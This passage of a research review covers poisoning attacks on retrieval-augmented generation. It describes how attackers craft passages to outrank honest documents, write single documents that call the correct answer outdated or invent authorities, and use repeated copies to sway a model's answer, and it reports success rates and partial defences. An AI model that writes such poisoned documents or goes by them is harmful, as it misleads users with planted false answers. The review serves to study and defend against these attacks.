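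The closeness of unpoisoned documents to the query explained the failures better than the size of the corpus did. In a medical collection where the attack always worked, the fifth-ranked unpoisoned document had an average cosine similarity of about 0.64 with the query. On MS MARCO, the average was 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. Adding documents to a corpus makes an attack harder, but corpora differ so much in how well they cover their queries that a large one can still be easy to poison.

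Texts made for one embedding model sometimes worked on others, with success rates from 0% to 100% depending on the pair. They transferred well within the Qwen family. All the rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests that each was measured on very few queries. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas found near-zero transfer, but their models were older and their passages had to serve many queries at once, so it isn't clear which difference explains the lower rates.

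### A chat system and a product search

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested passages they had already made for the Harry Potter concept on a popular open-source chat application, which ran locally with the seven Harry Potter books as its corpus. The application used MiniLM, one of the more resistant retrievers. They inserted ten passages at random positions in the first book. The application then split the text by its own method, and the resulting chunks often combined part of a poisoned passage with part of the story. GPT-4 supplied 20 questions about how the books present Harry.

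A poisoned passage reached the top 3 for 65% of the questions. The control, the same negative statement without the optimised words, reached the top 3 for 5%. The answers turned negative about Harry for 35% of questions with the optimised passages and for none with the plain statement. Ben-Tov and Sharif used GPT-4 to judge the tone of the answers and checked its judgements by hand.

The control shows that the optimised words got the statement retrieved, even though the attackers had prepared them for a different corpus and different questions. It can't show how persuasive the statement was, because the plain version hardly ever reached the model. Placing the plain statement directly in the model's context would have tested that. The sample is also small, since 65% is 13 questions and 35% is seven.

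The second case study simulated product search. Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and wrote an advertisement for it, whose claims included that the phone deletes its owner's most important photos. They added ten passages containing this text to MS MARCO, along with 200 passages promoting real competitors, and searched with queries written as if by people shopping for a phone. Ten plain copies of the advertisement never reached the top 10, while ten optimised versions reached it for 76.2% of the held-out queries. The iPhone appeared for 75.0%, down from 77.5%, and about 115,000 passages in the corpus contained an iPhone keyword.

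The competition makes this a demanding test, but two choices helped the attacker. The retriever was E5, which is easier to attack than MiniLM. A language model also wrote both the attack queries and the test queries, and real shoppers would probably phrase their questions in more varied ways. No model read the search results, so the experiment does not show whether an assistant would have recommended the phone.

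### One image for 21,000 captions

Zhang and colleagues obtained the most extreme ranking result. They made a hub by slightly changing the pixels of a random photograph, using only 100 sample captions and the model ImageBind. In a search of 5,000 photographs with 25,000 captions as queries, this manufactured hub ranked first for more than 21,000 of the captions.

The correct photograph ranked first for 48.4% of captions before the attack and 10.9% afterwards. The share of captions for which it ranked in the top 10 fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because one hub takes up only one place. A RAG system with k = 5 would still pass four documents besides the hub to the model.

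The attack exploits the fact that models that embed text and images together place captions and photographs in separate regions. As a result, a caption and its own photograph have an average cosine of only 0.31, while the hub had a cosine of 0.39 with captions in general. When Zhang and colleagues also used images as queries, in a different collection of 200 images, the hub on ImageBind ranked first for only 5.5% of them.

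The same result should not be expected for text, where one GASLITE passage aimed at all subjects reached the top 10 for no queries. That corpus was more than 1,700 times as large, and the attack used words instead of pixels. In both settings, it matters how tightly the target queries cluster. Hubs aimed at captions containing a certain word ranked first for 28.6% of them, presumably because captions that share a word can describe different scenes. Hubs aimed at a cluster of captions with similar embeddings ranked first for all of them, but also for 8.6% of unrelated captions.

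### Rank against natural appearance

Words that raise a document's rank often make it look odd or dilute its message. Zhong and colleagues tested how much including a set message reduces retrieval by fixing a conspiracy claim at the start of their passages. On Contriever, a single passage then reached the top 20 for 11.7% of Natural Questions queries, compared with 84.2% when the method could choose every word. With ten passages, the figure was 59.6%, compared with 98.1%.

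Making a poisoned document read more naturally can also make it rank lower. Researchers often measure naturalness by perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, developed a method that uses no queries and rewrites an existing document into a different text with a similar embedding. On one standard set of queries, its documents had an average perplexity of 189 and reached the top 10 for 43% of queries, while documents made by word substitution had an average perplexity of 6,033 and reached it for 68%. Word substitution also did better in the top 10 on the other five query sets, though the two methods were about level in the top 50 on most of them. The methods differ in more than fluency, so the comparison gives only a rough idea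 of how much natural wording lowers a document's ranking. A text with low perplexity can also be meaningless, and Li and colleagues describe their own documents as nonsensical.

The loss of success can be smaller than this. When Ben-Tov and Sharif made fluency part of GASLITE's objective, the passages kept most of their success on E5. Limiting the length of the embeddings reduced success more. On Contriever-MS, ten passages whose embeddings had to stay closer to normal lengths got past a length filter and into the top 10 for only 9.6% of queries on a concept. An attack that depends on unusually long embeddings loses its main advantage if it shortens them to look normal. A retriever that uses cosine similarity removes that advantage, but the defender can then no longer rely on unusual length as a warning sign.

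### From rank to answer

Many of the passages in these experiments contain no claim that a model could adopt. When a passage did carry a message, retrieving it did not guarantee that the model would act on it. In the Harry Potter test, the number of questions whose answers turned negative was about half the number that had a poisoned passage in the top 3. Chang and colleagues gave language models retrieved texts containing an instruction to give a fixed reply. In a fact-checking collection where those texts almost always reached the top 5, the share of queries that received the reply ranged from 10% to 80%, depending on the model.

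Those texts were commands, so even these results don't show how often a model would base its answer on false evidence. A document's rank doesn't show this either.

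## Experiments on complete RAG systems: how many poisoned documents an attack needs

An experiment on a complete RAG system tests the retrieval and generation conditions together. The best-known attack, PoisonedRAG, adds five poisoned documents per question and succeeds on almost every question. In later tests, one document of the same kind succeeded on roughly half of the questions. The other four therefore matter, perhaps because they agree with the first or because they push unpoisoned documents out of the top-k.

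### The design of PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues build each poisoned text from two parts, one for each condition. One part states the false claim in about 30 words of ordinary prose. The other brings the text close to the target question in embedding space. The black-box attacker uses the question's wording for this second part, while the white-box attacker optimises the part with the retriever's gradients.

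A language model writes the claim. To test whether the claim meets the generation condition, the attacker gives it to a language model as the only context and asks the target question. If the model doesn't give the false answer, the attacker requests a new version. This took between 1.2 and 2.7 attempts on average, depending on the dataset.

To make five texts, the attacker repeats the procedure five times without coordinating the results. The texts differ because the writing model varies its wording. They share only the question they target and the answer they support. The attack therefore produces multi-document consensus, although it was designed for each text to work alone.

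Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three question sets, each with its own corpus: Natural Questions (2.7 million texts), MS MARCO (8.8 million) and HotpotQA (5.2 million). HotpotQA questions often require facts from more than one article. The researchers took 100 questions with short factual answers from each set and added five poisoned texts per question to the corpus. The retriever, Contriever, passed the top five texts to a language model, by default Google's PaLM 2, with an instruction to answer from these texts and to say so if they didn't contain the answer. Without an attack, the system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

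With the black-box attack, PaLM 2 gave the false answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. Across eight language models, including GPT-4, the ASR ranged from 88% to 99%. Access to the retriever's parameters hardly helped. On Natural Questions, the white-box attack filled every place in the top 5 with poisoned texts and the black-box attack filled 96% of them, but both had an ASR of 97%.

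The attack affected only the target questions. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 other questions from Natural Questions, the retriever fetched a text from the black-box attack for only 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. An attacker who wants to falsify the answers to 100 unrelated questions therefore needs 500 texts, five for each question.

### What each part contributes

Zou and colleagues also tested the two parts separately, again with five texts per question. The table shows the poisoned texts' share of the top 5, followed by the ASR.

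| Content of each poisoned text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100%, ASR 3% | 100%, ASR 6% | 100%, ASR 2% |
| False claim only | 48%, ASR 69% | 99%, ASR 100% | 36%, ASR 57% |
| Both | 96%, ASR 97% | 100%, ASR 99% | 89%, ASR 91% |

The claim alone succeeded for 69% of questions on Natural Questions, where the retriever fetched fewer than half of the claim-only texts. The model read an average of 2.4 of them, compared with 4.8 of the full texts, so the lower success rate doesn't show that the claim alone was less persuasive. On HotpotQA, the retriever fetched nearly all of the claim-only texts, and they succeeded for every question. They were probably easier to retrieve there because HotpotQA's questions tend to name several people, places or works, and a text that answers such a question is likely to repeat those names.

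So the added question mostly helps with retrieval. Zou and colleagues suspect it also makes the claim slightly more persuasive, because the black-box attack sometimes did better than the white-box attack, which replaces the question with optimised, less readable words.

### Five poisoned documents in five places

If an attacker adds N poisoned documents and the retriever fetches a share r of them, the top-k contains

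N × r poisoned documents and k − N × r others.

On Natural Questions, N and k are both 5 and r is 0.96, so the model reads an average of 4.8 poisoned documents and 0.2 unpoisoned ones. At least 80 of the 100 questions must have had only poisoned documents in the top 5. The 97% therefore mainly measures what a model does when every document it reads supports the same false answer and its instructions tell it to rely on those documents. The unpoisoned documents were still in the corpus, but the model rarely saw them.

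With k fixed at 5, each extra poisoned document in the top-k adds a document supporting the false claim and removes one that might have contradicted it. Zou and colleagues varied the number of poisoned documents from one to five without separating these two effects. The table gives their black-box results. The figures in brackets show what the ASR would be if every poisoned document had the same independent chance of success as a single one.

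| Poisoned documents in the top 5 | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% (73%) | 64% (79%) | 65% (69%) |
| 3 | 84% (86%) | 78% (90%) | 84% (82%) |
| 4 | 90% (93%) | 88% (96%) | 93% (90%) |
| 5 | 100% (96%) | 100% (98%) | 99% (94%) |

The figures in brackets come from a simple formula. If one document succeeds with probability a, then at least one of n independent documents succeeds with probability

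1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

For Natural Questions, a is 0.48, so the formula gives 1 − 0.52² = 0.73 for two poisoned documents. The formula leaves out any benefit from agreement between poisoned documents or from removing honest ones. It still comes close to the measured rates on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, but it is too high for two to four documents on HotpotQA. The measured rate is higher than the formula's on all three datasets only with five poisoned documents, when no honest document is left.

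Agreement may still have an effect. Some questions are harder to attack than others, so five attempts at the same question aren't independent, and without any effect from agreement the success rate would rise more slowly than the formula predicts. Agreement could make up the difference, and so could the loss of unpoisoned documents. But the rise from about 50% to 100% isn't by itself evidence that agreement helps, because repeated attempts alone could produce most of it.

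### More honest documents in the context

The effect of unpoisoned documents is easier to see when k increases and the number of poisoned documents stays at five. On HotpotQA, the black-box attack's ASR fell from 99% at k = 5 to 41% at k = 50, where about 45 of the documents were unpoisoned. The same five poisoned texts agreed with one another in both cases, so their agreement wasn't enough to maintain the original success rate. The comparison is imperfect because a longer context may affect the model in other ways and many of the 45 documents probably didn't contain the answer.

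*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later tested PoisonedRAG with fewer poisoned documents, which also made up a smaller share of the context. PoisonedRAG was a baseline for the paper's own attack, which splits a false claim between documents. The test added two PoisonedRAG texts per question and set k to 10, so poisoned texts could fill at most a fifth of the context. PoisonedRAG's ASR was 32.3% on Natural Questions, 76.2% on HotpotQA and 51.3% on MS MARCO.

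The fall from 97% to 32.3% on Natural Questions is the most striking of the three, but the general effect is smaller. Zou and colleagues also tested one poisoned document among five, which is again a fifth of the context, and found success rates of 48%, 54% and 44% on the three datasets. Their average of 49% is close to the retest's 53%, even though the retest used a different model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two documents supporting the false claim instead of one. The results on individual datasets differ far more, with some higher in the retest and others lower, so the poisoned share of the context can't be the only factor.

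An ASR for PoisonedRAG means little without N, k and the retrieval rate. With five poisoned texts, a system that returns 20 documents is much harder to attack than one that returns five, even if the retriever, model and corpus are the same.

### Taking the poisoned documents away again

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, removed documents from the context to study what successful attacks depend on. For each question, they recorded the answer with and without poisoning, and with and without a defence. They kept the question, the false answer, the model and its settings the same in all four conditions. Comparing the answers shows which ones changed because of the poison and which contained the false answer even without it.

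They then deleted the poisoned documents from the context and asked the question again. The remaining documents kept their order, and the retriever fetched no replacements. In another test, they kept one poisoned document at a time and checked whether it alone produced the false answer.

The main experiment used PoisonedRAG texts, the model Llama-3-8B and the top 5 documents from Contriever, with 100 questions from each of two datasets.

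| Result | Natural Questions, 1 text | Natural Questions, 5 texts | HotpotQA, 1 text | HotpotQA, 5 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers containing the false answer | 64 | 92 | 60 | 96 |
| Of these, absent without poisoning | 62 | 90 | 46 | 79 |
| Of these, absent again after removal | 60 | 87 | 45 | 74 |
| Successes that one text could reproduce | 60 of 64 | 91 of 92 | 57 of 60 | 96 of 96 |

Successful attacks rarely needed more than one poisoned text. With five poisoned texts on Natural Questions, at least one of them could produce the false answer alone in 91 of the 92 successful attacks. With a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, one text was enough in all 95 successful attacks on HotpotQA. With Mistral-7B, one text was enough in at least 94% of successful attacks in every setting tested.

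Adding one text is less effective than adding five. When Dahal and Xiong added only one text per question, the false answer appeared for 64 questions instead of 92. The removal test is easier for the attacker in two ways. The remaining text competed with few or no honest documents, because the five poisoned texts had already displaced most of them and they did not return when the other poisoned texts were removed. The test also required only one of the five texts to succeed, which gave the attacker up to five attempts. PoisonedRAG selects texts that work alone when it makes them, so most could be expected to work in this test.

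The removal test weakens the claim that agreement explains the success of the five-text attack. Five texts succeeded on 28 more questions than one text did, but one text did nearly as well as five once the honest documents were removed. Displacement and repeated attempts could therefore account for most or all of the difference. Agreement may still have contributed, for example where honest documents remained in the context. Showing that it did would require an experiment that adds agreeing documents while keeping the honest ones in place.

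Dahal and Xiong also found that the usual scoring method can greatly overstate success, because it counts any output that contains the false answer, even one that rejects it. With one poisoned text and no defence, 60 HotpotQA outputs contained the false answer, but a language model used as a judge classified only 35 as endorsing it. On Natural Questions, 64 contained it and 42 endorsed it. The judge gave no definite verdict on nine of the HotpotQA outputs, so 35 may be slightly too low. Human labels matched the judge's on 64 of the 69 checked outputs for which it gave a definite verdict on endorsement. Even without poisoning, 17 of the 100 HotpotQA outputs contained the "false" answer.

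Zou and colleagues found a much smaller gap between automatic and manual scoring, but their model was given almost nothing except poisoned text. A model that is also given clean documents is more likely to mention both the correct answer and the attacker's. Automatic scoring therefore probably overstates success more for single-document attacks than for attacks that fill the whole context.

### One document that explains the others away

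Even when a RAG system retrieves five documents, a single poisoned one may compete with only one or two that contradict it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had GPT-4o-mini check the top 5 documents for each of 50 questions from Natural Questions, with no poisoned documents in the corpus. For most questions, fewer than three of the five supported the correct answer, and only a few questions had four. The other documents were on related topics but didn't answer the question.

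This helps to explain why a single PoisonedRAG text often succeeds. Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured an ASR of 52% to 69% for one such text on Natural Questions, depending on which of four GPT models answered. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, also adds one document, but gives the model a reason to disregard the others by presenting the correct answer as outdated and the false one as its replacement. The attacker has to know the correct answer, which is usually easy to find out by asking the system before the attack. CorruptRAG's two versions reached an ASR of 85% to 97% on the same questions, and 84% to 98% on HotpotQA and MS MARCO.

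The retriever fetched CorruptRAG's documents about as often as PoisonedRAG's, so the gain must come from how the model uses them. CorruptRAG's ASR also stayed at a similar level when Zhang, Chen and colleagues raised k from 5 to 30. PoisonedRAG lost more than half of its success on HotpotQA when k rose to 50, even with five poisoned texts. The two tests used different models and different values of k, but the contrast makes sense, because a document that only asserts the false answer becomes one claim among many as the context grows. If a poisoned document has already described the competing answer as out of date, further documents with that answer are consistent with what it says.

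The poisoned document in *DenialRAG* names the correct answer, rejects it as a mistake and gives an invented reason why people believed it. Earlier attacks mostly avoided the correct answer, presumably because mentioning it could bring out what the model had learnt in training. The explicit rejection was the most important part of the document. When a variant left it out and only asserted the false answer, the average ASR across four models fell by 20.5 percentage points on Natural Questions, 12.6 on HotpotQA and 18.2 on MS MARCO.

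Both attacks give the model an explanation of why an existing majority of documents is wrong, instead of creating a new majority. A system that relies on honest documents outnumbering false ones is therefore less safe than one would conclude from the PoisonedRAG experiments alone.

### Agreement asserted inside one document

A single document can also claim that many sources agree. *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced AuthChain, which supports the false answer with a chain of evidence and invented experts or institutions. AuthChain is also meant to work on questions that involve several linked facts, where a simple assertion may not cover every step. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines an invented event that supposedly made the old answer obsolete with a list of authorities that supposedly accept the new one.

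A single poisoned document can claim that several sources agree, even though no other retrieved document supports the claim. Neither this nor agreement between several poisoned documents provides independent evidence, since one attacker can invent five institutions or write five documents. Claiming the agreement in one document takes less work and uses only one place in the top-k.

Across four small open models, ToxicRAG had an attack success rate of 86% to 91% on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS MARCO. For every combination of dataset and model, its rate was 0 to 11 percentage points above that of the strongest competing single-document attack. But the corpora were tiny. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 unpoisoned passages, just over one per target question, alongside 100 poisoned documents, so nearly half of the corpus was poisoned.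 HotpotQA had 200 unpoisoned passages and MS MARCO had 9,139.

Models in this test could seldom read more than one or two honest documents about a question from Natural Questions, so the results don't show that a claimed consensus can outweigh a real one. The attack success rate was lowest on the largest corpus, as one would expect if competition from honest documents matters, but the datasets also differ in other ways. The poisoned document contains both an invented event and an invented consensus, so its overall success rate doesn't isolate the effect of the consensus.

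### Single-document attacks on newer models

*DenialRAG* compares these attacks most fully. It tests eight language models with one poisoned document per question, Contriever as the retriever and k = 5. It uses 100 questions from each of the same three datasets and includes only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. It does not test ToxicRAG. The table gives the average ASR over the three datasets.

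| Model | PoisonedRAG, one text | AuthChain | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 85% | 77% | 90% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 53% | 79% | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 73% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47% | 60% | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 79% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% | 52% | 52% |

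Newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.2 gave the false answer more often than the older GPT-4o under all four attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted three of them fairly well but gave CorruptRAG's answer to 79% of questions. A developer who tested GPT-5.5 only against AuthChain or DenialRAG would greatly underestimate the risk. The results don't explain why this model accepts a claim that an answer is out of date more readily than a claim that it was always mistaken. One possibility is that models learn to treat retrieved documents as newer than their training data, which is often the reason for using RAG.

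AuthChain, which adds invented authority to its documents, beat the plain PoisonedRAG text by 26 points on LLaMA-3.1-8B and 21 points on GPT-4o-mini, but by only one point on DeepSeek-V4-flash, and it did slightly worse on GPT-5.5. Its documents also differ from PoisonedRAG's in other ways, so even the large gains don't isolate the effect of claimed agreement. The results do suggest that AuthChain's additions are less effective on the latest models tested.

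The success rates are also lower than in some of the original papers. CorruptRAG's more natural version reached 85% with GPT-4o on Natural Questions when its designers tested it, but 44% in this comparison. The success rate of the plain PoisonedRAG text fell from 52% to 33% with the same model. This comparison left out questions that the system got wrong before the attack, which probably explains part of the difference, because the model is likely to be easier to mislead on those. The newly generated documents and the retriever version may also have differed. Because results for the same attack vary this much between tests, small gaps between attacks are hard to interpret, especially with only 100 questions per dataset.

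ASR differed even more between models when the poisoned document gave a command. A single document with a direct instruction had an average ASR of 94% on GPT-5.2 and 37% on DeepSeek-V4-flash. The models most vulnerable to false evidence were not always the most vulnerable to commands. On Mistral-7B, the model most vulnerable to DenialRAG, the instruction succeeded for only 49% of questions.

### How far the results carry to realistic pipelines

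Most of these experiments use a simple pipeline in which the retriever searches once and passes its top 5 results straight to the model. Zou and colleagues also tested PoisonedRAG on more elaborate systems, still with five poisoned texts per question. The table gives the black-box results.

| System | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pipeline | 97% | 99% | 91% |
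| Same pipeline, 21 million Wikipedia passages | 95% | 100% | 94% |
| Self-RAG | 77% | 87% | 73% |
| CRAG | 78% | 76% | 74% |
| Agent that searches in several steps | 72% | 58% | 52% |

A larger corpus gave no protection. The Wikipedia corpus had almost eight times as many passages as the one for Natural Questions, but few of the extra passages can have been closer to a question than a poisoned text that begins with that question. This result depends on the attacker knowing the question's exact wording.

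Self-RAG trains the language model to decide when to use retrieved documents and to criticise its own answers. CRAG uses a smaller model to grade how relevant the retrieved documents are. Both reduced the ASR, but it stayed above 70%. They mostly check whether a document is relevant to the question, and a poisoned document is highly relevant. It may even look more relevant than an unpoisoned one, because it deals only with the question.

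Rerankers probably have the same weakness. A reranker is a second model that reads the question together with each candidate document and reorders the candidates before the language model sees them. This can remove meaningless strings that an attacker optimised only for the first retriever. But a reranker is likely to favour fluent text that repeats the question and answers it directly, whether or not the answer is true. The CRAG results support this, although grading documents, as CRAG does, isn't quite the same as reordering them.

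The attack succeeded least often against the agent, but it still worked for more than half of the questions on every dataset. The agent alternates between reasoning and searching, and writes its own search queries. A poisoned text tailored to the user's question may be further from those queries, and the agent has several chances to find unpoisoned documents. Both could plausibly explain the lower ASR, but the experiment didn't test them separately.

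Chunking, the division of files into passages before indexing, can help or hinder an attacker. A PoisonedRAG text is much shorter than the 800-token passages that OpenAI's search uses by default, so it stays intact if the attacker uploads it as a separate file. If the attacker inserts it into a long page, the passage also contains unrelated text, which moves the passage's embedding away from the question. A passage boundary can also separate the part that gets the text retrieved from the part that contains the claim. Surrounding unrelated text didn't stop the attack on the Harry Potter chat system, but that attack used optimised words and ten insertions.

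Overlapping passages also complicate the count of poisoned documents. If two overlapping passages from one poisoned file both contain the false claim and reach the top-k, the model receives the claim twice. The second passage displaces another honest one and creates the appearance of agreement, without the attacker having to write a second document. A system can avoid this by merging overlapping passages from the same file before passing them to the model.

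## Controlled experiments on how models weigh agreement between documents

Controlled experiments can leave out the retriever to separate the effect of agreement between documents from the effect of displacing honest ones. Researchers choose what the model reads, then add a document that agrees with one already there while keeping the opposing document in place. Any change in the answer then comes from the added document. Whether the answer should change depends on where that document came from.

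### When agreement is evidence

Suppose a claim starts with odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. A source then reports that the claim is true, and sources of this kind make such a report three times as often when the claim is true as when it is false. By Bayes' rule, the report multiplies the odds by 3. If three sources have each checked the claim for themselves, their reports multiply the odds three times:

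1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3/1, a probability of 75%

If one author wrote the first report and the other two are copies of it, only the first is evidence. The copies would repeat it whether it was right or wrong, so they multiply the odds by 1:

1/9 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 1/3, a probability of 25%

A model that counts copies as witnesses makes exactly this error, and treats a claim that is probably false as probably true.

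Different authors can make the same mistake if they rely on the same source. Two reporters who use the same press release, for example, provide more evidence than one reporter but less than two independent ones. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how many independent reports would provide as much evidence as three agreeing reports that pass through one source, if each report is right 65% of the time. The answer is three if the reports' errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 if the correlation is 0.6, and one if the reports always agree.

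An attacker's documents are even weaker evidence than the copies in the example, because the attacker would publish the claim whether or not it was true. A reader who knew this would leave the odds at 1 to 9 however many documents there were. A model can work this out only from the text and perhaps the name of a source. Retrieval makes the problem worse because identical passages have identical embeddings, so if one copy is close to the question, all of them are.

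Repeated text is not a reliable sign of an attack either. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copying came from news agencies, shared ownership and syndication.

### Separating a majority from repetition

In 2024, Jin and colleagues (*Tug-of-War between Knowledge*) and Xie and colleagues (*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*) found that models tend to follow the majority when documents conflict. In the same year, Wan, Wallace and Klein (*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*) tested which of two opposing web texts would decide a model's answer to a contested question, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. A text's relevance to the question mattered far more than scientific references or a neutral tone. Retrievers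 also select for relevance, so the relevance that gets a poisoned document into the top-k may also help it change the answer.

The majority findings don't show whether an additional source or the repetition of an answer changes the model's output, because a second supporting document usually adds both. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) separated the two.

The experiments used 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The models were tested on 7,440 conflicts about invented people, buildings, events and other things. In each conflict, two tables describe the same thing but differ in one detail, such as whether a hall seats 250 or 280. Because the things are invented, there is no right answer that the models could have learnt in training. The sources were also invented, and were government agencies, newspapers,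 private individuals or social-media users.

To measure a preference between sources, the researchers ask the same question twice, first with no sources named and then with a source above each table. The model has to choose answer A or B, and they record the probability it assigns to each letter:

preference for A's source = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named)

Suppose the probability of A rises from 50% to 60% when a government agency is named above A's table and a social-media user above B's. The preference for the government is then 10 percentage points. Subtracting the original 50% removes any leaning towards A unrelated to the source. Schuster and colleagues also showed every pair in both orders, because models often favour an option for its position.

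All 13 models favoured an answer with a named source over one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social-media users below both. Eleven of the models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. These preferences could help protect a RAG system against poisoning, but only if the system itself records where each document came from. If the source's name is part of the text, an attacker can invent a respectable source.

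The main experiment set the highest-ranked source type, a government agency, against the lowest, social media. One table attributed to the agency gave one answer, and social media supported the other in one of three ways. The table below shows how much each type of support shifted the average preference compared with a single user and a single table.

| Support from social media | Named sources | Copies of the table | Shift |
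|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, with a table each | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| Two users, named above one table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the table shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |

The two conditions with a repeated table had similar results. If the shift depended on the number of sources, the first two shifts would be about equal and the third would be close to zero. Adding a second user when the table already appeared twice raised the shift by only 3.9 points, while adding a second copy when there were already two users raised it by 27.7. All 13 models favoured the social-media answer over the government's when the page had two copies of the table, even if both came from one user, but they still preferred the government's answer when two users appeared above a single table.

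The comparison may understate how much models respond to the number of sources, because a second name in a heading may be much easier to overlook than a second table. The result for the single user doesn't depend on this comparison. Showing one user's table twice moved the preference by 30 points, even though it added no source and no information. This is repetition bias, a model's tendency to favour a claim because it appears more often, even when no new source supports it.

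Repetition also outweighed the models' preference for named sources. Most models favoured a table that appeared twice without a source over a table that appeared once with a named source. The preference for the repeated table was strongest when neither table had a source, so source names still have some influence.

These results partly answer a question that the removal tests on PoisonedRAG left open. The opposing document stayed in the context throughout, so displacement can't explain the shift. But the experiment doesn't show how much of PoisonedRAG's success comes from repetition, because the attack's five texts differ in wording and their claims may conflict with what the model learnt in training.

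### Instructions and fine-tuning

Schuster and colleagues first tried to reduce the bias by instructing the models to identify the sources behind each answer, assess their credibility and not let simple repetition influence the choice. This moved preferences back towards the more credible source, and it worked better against repetition by one user than against two users with a table each. In most cases, it didn't restore the original ranking.

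They then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in the study. A frozen copy of the model served as the teacher and received each conflict without repetition. The model being trained received the same conflict with one table repeated, and training pushed its answer probabilities towards the teacher's. A second part of the objective kept its answers to conflicts without repetition close to the teacher's, to preserve its source preferences. The training conflicts used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media.

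The fine-tuning, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. The largest cut came when a repeated table without a source opposed a government table, where the shift fell from 45.9 points to 9.6. In the same test, the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. When the repeated table came from a social-media user, the shift fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

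A model trained to disregard repeated text might give too little weight to independent evidence written in the same form. After training, the model's responses to two users with a table each were closer to its responses to two users above one table. That is the right behaviour if the second table is a copy. But if two people had checked the fact separately and written it down in the same standard form, the second table would be real evidence.

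The study as a whole also has limits that matter for RAG. The models had to choose between two letters and couldn't reason step by step first. When Schuster and colleagues added a third option, that the question can't be answered, most models chose one of the two answers most of the time, though some larger models gave the third option a probability of 40% or more. The documents were short tables with equally plausible answers, whereas real documents differ in style, detail and plausibility. The repeated tables were also exact copies, which an operator could find and delete more easily than reworded ones.

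### Reworded copies and different outlets

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested the effect of reworded copies using GroupQA, a set of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions with about nine web documents each. For each question, the model first answered without documents. It then received either distinct documents or paraphrases of a single document, all of which opposed its answer. The table shows how often the model changed its answer and, when it did, how many documents that took on average.

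| Model | Distinct documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6%, after 1.5 | 76.5%, after 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7%, after 1.4 | 75.6%, after 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9%, after 1.3 | 69.8%, after 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3%, after 1.3 | 73.7%, after 2.0 |

Paraphrases changed more answers than distinct documents did on all four models, by 6 to 12 percentage points. Naphade concludes that repeating an argument can be more persuasive than distinct support. However, when distinct documents did change an answer, they did so sooner, as the second figure in each cell shows. Document quality may also explain part of the gap. In Naphade's labelling, three quarters of the documents in GroupQA are weak evidence, so a set of distinct documents may contain several that barely address the question. Paraphrases of a clear document are all clear. Still, the models' answers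 kept changing as paraphrases were added, even though a rational reader would learn almost nothing from the second one.

When the models read all the documents for a question, on both sides, their answers matched the majority in 68% to 73% of cases. This match rate overstates how much the models follow the majority, because reading the documents changed only 10% to 22% of the answers. In most of the matches, the model would have given the same answer without any documents. The majority preference is easier to see when the model has no prior answer, as with the facts invented by Schuster and colleagues.

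A user can't easily tell from an answer that repetition produced it. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer most if removed, and it named the right one for only 26% of questions. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave three models conflicting documents on 100 of the contested questions from Wan, Wallace and Klein. About half of the claims in the answers were supported by some documents and contradicted by others, even though a claim that acknowledged both sides would have counted as supported. Asking the models for balance hardly changed this share.

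Metales and colleagues varied the wording of reports and the number of outlets separately. They gave four models false statements about invented people, with one or more news reports supporting each statement and none opposing it. The models had to judge whether each statement was true. Each figure in the table is the share of 80 false statements that the model judged true.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Phi-4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
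|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
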